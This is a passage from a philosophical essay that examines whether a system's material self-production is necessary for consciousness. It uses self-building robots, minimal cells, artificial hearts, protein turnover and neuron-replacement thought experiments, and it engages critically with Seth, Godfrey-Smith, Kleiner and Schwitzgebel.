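Share of mass is a poor measure of self-production, because by that measure the robot produces itself more fully than a person does. About 60 per cent of an adult's weight is water, and nearly all of it came from food and drink as water. The body therefore makes at most about 40 per cent of its own mass, less than half the robot's share.

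We could avoid this by calling water a raw material and leaving it out, but we would first need a view about which things count as the body's working parts. Water dissolves the molecules that have to meet in a cell, and it helps proteins fold and membranes hold together, all without changing into anything else. If we left it out, the result would depend more on our view of what counts as a working part than on mass.

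We can also measure the robot's self-production by function. Suppose it has 50 manufacturing processes, one for each kind of part it makes, and each needs a frame to hold the material, a motor, a cutting tool and a processor to control them. The robot makes all of these except the processor, so by this count it supplies 75 per cent of what its manufacturing requires. But if we count only the processes for which it supplies everything, its score is 0 out of 50.

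Only the lower score reflects how much the robot's production depends on deliveries. If the robot runs one processor at a time and each lasts five years, it will be unable to make anything 15 years after deliveries stop, at the latest. It would stop making all its other parts for lack of 200 grams of processors, one five-hundredth of its weight. A robot that made its own processors but bought its casing could make a smaller share of its mass and still keep manufacturing, even with a few holes in the casing.

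But if we counted only processes that don't rely on anything bought, some people would also score close to zero. A few patients live for months, or even years, with an artificial heart. They can't make another one, and hardly any process in their bodies would continue for long without it. Yet they are plainly alive, and they can tell us that they are conscious.

The robot's processors arguably differ from the patient's heart because they control manufacturing, whereas the heart only keeps it supplied. The patient's cells still contain all the machinery that makes proteins, and they make that machinery themselves. The robot can't make its processors, the crucial component that turns its motors and tools into a manufacturing system. But the difference is only partial, because the robot does make the motors and tools. So the patient makes nearly all of her productive machinery, and the robot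 makes a good deal of its own.

### Thresholds and degrees

The examples in the table don't fit easily with Maturana and Varela's view that a system either is autopoietic or isn't. Bich and Arnellos mention several researchers who started from autopoiesis but tried to compensate for its "all-or-nothing" character.

| System | Does it fit its own parts? | What does it make? | What finished parts or help does it still need? |
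|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot | Yes | A coating and, at most, simple joints between pieces | All its main components |
| A robot made of Truss Links | Yes, with a person steering | Larger structures made of whole links | The links and an operator |
| A RepRap printer | No, people assemble it | Plastic parts | Motors, electronics, metal parts and assembly |
| The imaginary 90 per cent robot | Yes | Its frame, motors and tools | Batteries, sensors and processors |
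| A minimal cell | Yes | Its proteins, DNA and RNA | Perhaps a few small molecules that work as they arrive |
| A person | Yes | Nearly all her proteins, and her cells | Some vitamins, and sometimes donated blood or an artificial heart |

The systems don't fall on a single scale. A Truss Link robot is better than a RepRap at fitting parts but worse at making them, and there is no obvious way to weigh one ability against the other. How often a system replaces its parts would add another scale. Anyone who says that self-production comes in degrees should therefore specify what they are measuring.

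Defenders of a threshold can point out that complete closure is different from 99 per cent closure. A factory that makes every part it needs could run for as long as its ore and power lasted, while one that cannot make one essential part will stop when its spares run out. Freitas and Merkle likewise treat partial closure as enough only for partial self-replication. But this threshold measures independence from outside suppliers, and people don't meet it, since someone who eats no vitamin C will get scurvy within a few months.

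A lower threshold might require a system to make the parts that make its other parts. Most cells would pass because they make their own ribosomes, but a red blood cell would fail because it has none. A mitochondrion would also fail. In humans, it makes only 13 of its roughly 1,000 kinds of protein and gets the rest, including those in its own ribosomes, from the surrounding cell. The patient with an artificial heart would pass, and the 90 per cent robot would fail because it can't make processors. These verdicts are sensible, and the threshold explains why losing the ability to make processors is worse than losing the ability to make casings.

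Even this threshold isn't sharp. The human body can't make folate, a vitamin it needs to make some of the building blocks of DNA, though it does alter the folate it eats before using it. If the threshold were complete self-manufacture, a robot that had made all its own parts for a century would no longer count as producing itself once it bought a screw. We could instead require something to make *nearly* all of its productive machinery, but then there would be borderline cases. A robot might learn to make its circuit boards, then its simpler chips, and finally its processors, with no obvious day on which it began to produce itself.

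## Whether producing one's own material matters to consciousness

If a robot bought its processors for years and then started making identical ones itself, it would run the same programs as before. But if consciousness requires material self-production, this change could determine whether the robot has any experiences. A defender of premise 1 has to explain why it would matter who made the processors.

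### From blood pressure to cells

Seth's explanation starts from predictive processing, a family of theories according to which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. In a dark bedroom, you might see a person in the corner, then look again and see a coat on a hook. Seth thinks that what we consciously perceive is the brain's current best guess.

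The brain also makes guesses about the body, such as how fast the heart is beating, but mostly to control it. It can treat a prediction as a target and act to make it come true. For example, your blood pressure rises briefly when you stand up so that you don't faint. Seth thinks this difference in purpose helps explain why experiences differ. Vision shows us objects in space because its predictions are about what is there, while emotions feel good or bad because their predictions are about keeping the body going.

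Each neuron, like the body as a whole, has to regulate itself to stay alive. Seth cites a study by Chintaluri and Vogels which suggests that some of a neuron's electrical spikes protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If that is right, a neuron's signalling can't be cleanly separated from its self-maintenance.

To connect this work with perception, Seth uses the free energy principle, a mathematical theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Its central quantity can be written as

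F = −ln p(s) + D

Here s is what a system senses, and p(s) is the probability that the system's model of the world assigns to sensing it. The term −ln p(s), called surprise, is about 0.7 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. D measures how far the system's guess about the causes of s is from the best guess its model allows. D is never negative, so a system that keeps F low also keeps surprise low. For a living thing, the unsurprising states are roughly the ones in which it stays alive, so being on a beach is a high-surprise state for a fish.

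Seth suggests that a cell that rebuilds itself, a body that regulates itself and a brain that perceives all minimize free energy, and that this is more than a metaphor. He grants that the larger claims of the free energy principle, and its relation to autopoiesis, are still much disputed.

This account's claim about the body is plausible, but it concerns regulation rather than making parts. Your body raises your blood pressure by tightening blood vessels and speeding up the heart, without building new parts. A machine made of lasting parts could also keep itself within safe limits, for example by moving into the shade when it got too hot. Cells have to rebuild themselves to stay within their limits, but that may only be because their materials are fragile.

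The journal published Seth's article with 50 commentaries and his response, *The Stuff Matters*. One commentary, *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, is by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), who is also a biological naturalist. He accepts that prediction may be important to perception in many animals but denies that organisms act to reduce surprise. A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a den, where little surprises him, but he has to leave it and face the uncertainties outside to mate. Seth had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction doesn't keep anything the same, and that a spider who stays in his den is in good health but leaves no offspring.

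His other example is a coral, which releases its eggs or sperm into the sea and gets no feedback on whether the timing was good, so acting well doesn't make its later sensations more predictable. *Steam-engine naturalism*, another reply to Seth, also objects to his use of predictive processing and free energy.

Godfrey-Smith's examples are compatible with Seth's account of emotion, because the brain could still use predictions to regulate the body. But they cast doubt on the idea that everything an organism does serves to minimize surprise. Without that idea, it is much less clear what a cell's production of enzymes has in common with a person's feelings.

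### Understanding experience and having it

Seth distinguishes an epistemic view, on which we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living systems, from an ontological view, on which consciousness itself depends on a living substrate. He considers the epistemic view easier to defend, though it relies on predictive processing being a useful framework.

Premise 1 needs the ontological view. You need to know about a grandfather clock's pendulum to understand why its case is so tall, but a quartz watch tells the time without a pendulum. Similarly, facts about living bodies might explain why hunger feels as it does to us, even if a machine without a living body had experiences of some other kind.

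Seth is most attracted to a strong form of the ontological view, on which consciousness depends on its living material roughly as digestion depends on real food. But he denies being a carbon chauvinist, someone who thinks only carbon-based life can be conscious, because he allows for living systems made of other materials.

This makes Seth's position more reasonable, but it also weakens one of the arguments for it. He points out that all known conscious systems are biological and alive, and concludes that biological naturalism is no more speculative than computational functionalism. All known conscious systems are also made largely of carbon compounds and water. If that doesn't show that carbon is necessary, then the fact that they all produce themselves doesn't show that self-production is necessary either. We need a further reason to think that one of these shared features matters and the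 other doesn't.

Seth also leaves open what distinguishes conscious living things from other living things. So even if he is right about life, something besides self-production has to explain why a person has experiences and a bacterium presumably doesn't.

### What Godfrey-Smith's case rests on

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, also connects experience with metabolism. He writes that living systems maintain their organization by taking in materials and energy, and that this activity creates a minimal kind of self. But in his argument about computers, he mostly discusses what cells do from moment to moment and says very little about how often they replace their parts, so he supports premise 1 less than the connection with metabolism might suggest.

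Metabolism takes place in water, at the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). At that scale, large molecules vibrate and rearrange themselves spontaneously, and water molecules hit each one trillions of times a second. The parts of a cell can't overpower this motion, so they work by biasing it in useful directions. The philosopher Leibniz argued that if you could walk around inside a thinking machine, as you can inside a mill, you would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the inside of a cell is so unlike a mill that our intuitions about mills are a poor guide to brains.

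Even single cells sense things and respond in ways that keep them alive. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it now with those it sensed a few seconds ago, and keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving. Godfrey-Smith thinks this brings it closer than a digital camera to having a point of view. He doubts that it has experiences, which he thinks require the richer sensing and action found in animals.

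Godfrey-Smith's argument about computers depends on how finely one describes what a system does. A computer and a brain can both store memories, but they differ in the details. A neuron that receives the same stimulus several times responds a little differently each time, and the brain can use this variation in learning. Small molecules such as nitric oxide spread among neurons, blood vessels and other cells, so the brain's signalling is not separate from its blood supply. Engineers design computers not to change in such ways merely through use. Godfrey-Smith concludes that we have no reason to think a computer of the usual kind could have experiences relevantly similar to ours, though he does not argue that it would have none.

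Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that this account fails to connect either cognition or experience with living activity, largely because of the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. Even if Rosenberg is wrong, Godfrey-Smith's argument gives little support to premise 1, because nitric oxide would spread the same way if the neurons releasing it were made of proteins that lasted a century.

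His more recent work is even further from self-production. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) proposes that the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms, in which charged particles flow back and forth across cell membranes, are part of what matters to consciousness. Different rhythms accompany sleep, wakefulness, anaesthesia and attention in people, flies, bees and octopuses. Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues could tell from one of these rhythms which object a fly was attending to. When they used a reward circuit in the fly's brain to switch its attention to a duller object, the rhythm changed too.

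Godfrey-Smith admits that the rhythms could be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer, and that evidence that changing the rhythm directly changes an animal's attention would be more convincing. Researchers have improved people's performance on memory tasks by using an electrical device on the scalp to make one slow rhythm more synchronized. That is better evidence that rhythms have effects, though it concerns memory and not whether someone is conscious.

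A computer program can represent these rhythms, but the hardware it runs on doesn't have them. Godfrey-Smith thinks that future hardware with something like cell membranes might have them, and he says that such a system "might not be fully alive". His description doesn't require the system to make the membranes itself. If rhythms of this kind turned out to be what computers lack for consciousness, a factory could perhaps build hardware that has them.

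### Whether machines could share the relevant properties

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to build AI systems, and some experimental chips work with continuous signals and precise timing. If self-maintenance helped organisms evolve, it might be useful in machines too. *Diverse Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by considering hybrids of evolved and engineered materials. It argues that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what conscious systems could be made of.

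Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they name a specific property as the one that matters, engineers may soon build a machine that has it, and the theory will then imply that the machine is alive or conscious. If they instead keep choosing whatever machines can't yet do, the theory only describes the current gap between machines and living things.

Material self-production holds up fairly well against this objection. It is a specific property, and no present computer has it. A defender can accept that a machine with a complete production loop of its own would meet the requirement, much as Seth accepts that a conscious AI would have to be a living one. The charge of filling gaps is harder to answer if self-production appeals mainly because computers lack it. The defender needs a reason to think self-production matters that would be just as good if computers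 made their own chips.

Kleiner proposes defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single kind of formal description captures what makes organisms able to feel pain. This definition would exclude some theories that appeal to life. Rosen described self-production with three maps, and Montévil and Mossio defined closure in similarly abstract terms. If having such an organization were exactly what made a system conscious, the theory would be a form of functionalism on Kleiner's definition, and it would allow machines with that organization to be conscious.

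Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides biological naturalists into two groups. One group thinks consciousness requires some broad ability that computers will never have, because only systems with, for example, a metabolism can have it. Schwitzgebel replies that a defender of this view would have to show both that the ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers couldn't realistically achieve it. Most of the abilities that leading scientific theories emphasize, such as monitoring one's own mental states, look like things a computer could do. If frogs are conscious, the defender would also have to say that no computer could ever match a frog in the required ability.

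According to Schwitzgebel, other biological naturalists hold that a computer might match the frog in all its broad abilities and still feel nothing, because consciousness depends on finer details. He replies that intelligent aliens have probably evolved in many different materials, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only those made of the same stuff as us were conscious. He also thinks that if consciousness makes no difference to learning, planning or cooperation, it no longer looks like an important psychological property.

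Premise 1 seems to belong with the view that finer details matter, because apart from growing and healing, it is hard to think of anything a frog does that requires it to make its own proteins. The argument about aliens has little force against the premise, because aliens that evolved would presumably have to grow and repair themselves, whatever they were made of, and so would probably produce themselves too. At most, the argument counts against carbon chauvinism, which Seth rejects anyway. The other reply is more damaging. Two frogs might catch flies, avoid snakes and learn equally well, even if one rebuilt its proteins and the other's never wore out. A defender of premise 1 would have to say that only the first could feel anything, and explain what the second was missing.

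### Experience changes faster than the brain's parts

If you burn your hand, the pain starts within about a second. Most proteins in a mouse's cortex have half-lives of between 3 and 13 days. For a protein with a half-life of 3 days, the share of copies that the brain replaces in one second is

ln 2 ÷ 259,200 ≈ 0.0000027

or fewer than three in a million. How could such slow replacement explain a pain that you didn't have a second ago?

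This objection is an inference from the protein measurements and does not appear in Kleiner's commentary or Schwitzgebel's essay. Seth's remarks about time make it more pressing. In a passage quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, he points out that a computation stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, and he contrasts this with brains. If the timing of brain processes matters to experience, the relevant processes are presumably the fast ones.

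Suppose a treatment makes every protein in a woman's brain last for a century and stops her neurons from making new ones, but the proteins otherwise work as before. A second later she burns her hand. Signals travel from her hand to her brain, rhythms cross her cortex, and she cries out, all as would have happened without the treatment. The only difference is that an untreated brain would have replaced a few proteins in every million during that second. It is very hard to believe that this difference would stop the burn from hurting.

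The difference would grow over the following days. She would probably have trouble forming lasting memories, because that seems to require new proteins, but people with severe amnesia still feel pain.

Experiments on animals have come close to the first few hours of this case. In the late 1960s, Samuel Barondes and H. D. Cohen gave mice acetoxycycloheximide, a drug that blocked about 95 per cent of protein synthesis in their brains. The mice could still learn which way to turn in a maze to escape an electric shock. They remembered it three hours later, but by six hours their memory was much worse than that of untreated mice. Bernard Agranoff found that goldfish injected with puromycin, another drug that blocks protein synthesis, could also learn to avoid a shock, but they remembered little of it days later.

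If mice can feel shocks at all, these mice presumably felt the shocks they learned to escape. The result suggests that the brain can support experience for hours while making very few new proteins, but it can't show that the brain could do so indefinitely. After five hours with no replacement, the brain would still have 95 to 99 per cent of its copies of a protein with a half-life in the usual range. The drug also left about 5 per cent of protein synthesis running, along with the rest of the cells' chemistry.

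There is also evidence on the other side. In 2012, Sharma, Nargang and Dickson put anisomycin, another such drug, directly into the hippocampus of anaesthetized rats. It strongly suppressed electrical activity there, and tended to suppress it more when it blocked more protein synthesis. Perhaps neurons need a steady supply of some short-lived proteins to fire, or perhaps the drug interferes with them in another way. If a lack of new proteins did silence the whole brain, the animal would presumably lose consciousness. But the silence would explain that by itself, so we would have no reason to think that production mattered in its own right.

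Losing energy has a much faster effect. In 1943, Rossen, Kabat and Anderson reported stopping the blood flow to young men's brains with an inflatable cuff around the neck. The men usually lost consciousness within ten seconds. Their brains had lost almost none of their proteins by then, but without oxygen they could not make enough ATP to work normally.

A defender might take this to show that metabolism matters from moment to moment, since cells rebuild ATP and many other small molecules very quickly. That seems true, but a red blood cell also rebuilds its ATP, even though it can't make enzymes. The chemistry that happens as fast as experience changes mostly supplies energy and signals. If that chemistry is what matters, giving a data centre its own chip plant would not bring its computers any closer to consciousness.

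A patient's neurons keep making proteins while she is unconscious under anaesthesia, as they do in dreamless sleep, so production can continue for hours without experience. Experience can also apparently last for hours when very little is being produced.

### Self-production as a background condition

The best reply is that self-production is meant to explain only what kind of system can have experiences, and that faster processes in the brain determine which experiences it has and when. On this view, an anaesthetized patient is still the right kind of system, but the fast processes are missing.

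This reply answers the simplest version of the objection. It fits naturally with Montévil and Mossio's theory, because a neuron's proteins can guide its electrical activity for milliseconds while the cell replaces them over days. It also fits premise 1, which is only that self-production is necessary.

It leaves open whether the woman with the durable brain is still the right kind of system to be conscious. If she isn't, she loses consciousness as soon as her neurons stop making proteins, although nearly everything in her brain carries on as before. If she remains conscious because her brain produced itself in the past, a machine that built itself once and stopped could qualify too. An exact copy of her assembled in a laboratory might then feel nothing when it burned its hand, merely because of how it came into existence.

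The defender could also say that the woman gradually stops being the right kind of system over the next few weeks. A country that stops holding elections gradually stops being a democracy, because voters can no longer remove a government they dislike. The defender needs a similar explanation of what the woman loses as her old proteins stay in place.

Seth could answer from his view that experience is connected with staying alive. An organism has something at stake, and feelings help it respond to what might harm it. But the treated woman still has a great deal at stake, since she needs food and oxygen, can bleed to death, and has a brain that regulates her body. This suggests that the reply is attractive because it appeals to vulnerability and self-regulation, and she has both without rebuilding her neurons. Seth allows that a robot that needed energy and an intact body might have them too.

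### Replacing neurons with lasting parts

Philosophers have long used a thought experiment to argue that the brain's material doesn't matter to consciousness. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices, each of which responds to any input just as the original neuron would. The person still behaves as before. David Chalmers argues that it would be implausible for her experience to fade while she kept insisting that nothing had changed, so the silicon brain is probably conscious too.

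Seth reports Ned Block's objection that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, something would happen to her experience during the operation, and she might not notice it. Godfrey-Smith objects instead that the devices couldn't do the same things as neurons. Silicon controllers would differ from neurons in their timing and in how they changed with use, so the person's behavior would change as well as her internal workings. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, which passes freely through membranes, so a silicon brain would need to detect it in an impossibly large number of places.

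These objections are reasonable, but they are mostly about silicon's ability to do what neurons do. A better test of whether self-production matters would keep the neurons and replace their proteins, a few at a time, with lasting versions that have the same shape, charge and chemical effects. The brain would keep its membranes, its nitric oxide and its rhythms. Its cells would lose some of their ability to change, since neurons adjust their connections partly by making and destroying proteins, but the surgeons could supply spare molecules for this. Godfrey-Smith's objection has much less force here, because the details he cares about hardly change. A defender of premise 1 would have to say that the person eventually loses consciousness anyway, or that the rest of her body produces enough of itself to make up for her brain.

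Bekkers and Ciaunica say their theory yields a falsifiable prediction about gradual neural substitution. They require a subject to produce itself, so a person would stop being a subject if lasting parts replaced so much of her that she no longer produced herself. But they also hold that a machine could imitate feeling perfectly without having any. If she still said she was in pain after the last replacement, they could reply that she was only imitating pain, so her report wouldn't refute them. If they predicted instead that she would stop behaving normally, an experiment could prove them wrong. However, Godfrey-Smith, who thinks the mind is physical, also expects silicon replacements to change behaviour, so confirming that prediction would not favour their theory over his.

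Their reason for requiring self-production depends on their idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally experiential. They picture reality as an ocean and a subject as a whirlpool that has to keep itself distinct from the surrounding water. Someone who thinks matter came first and minds developed later doesn't believe a subject has to keep itself distinct from a wider experience, and so needs another reason to accept the requirement.

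Bekkers and Ciaunica also use "consciousness" in an unusual way. They distinguish what an experience is like for someone, which is Nagel's sense, from the process of living through things as a self-maintaining organism. They call this process consciousness and say that it continues in dreamless sleep. They consider the objection that a machine might have experience in Nagel's sense without being alive, and reply that such experience would be so unlike ours that we should use a different word for it. But premise 1 is about experience in Nagel's sense, and the choice of word would hardly matter if a machine could have such experience, for example by being in agony.

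Their criterion may not even exclude a person whose whole brain consisted of lasting parts. Her liver, gut and skin would still rebuild themselves, so as a whole organism she would produce most of her living tissue. If that is enough, the part of her that thinks and feels need not produce itself, and an ordinary computer that controlled a living body might also meet the requirement.
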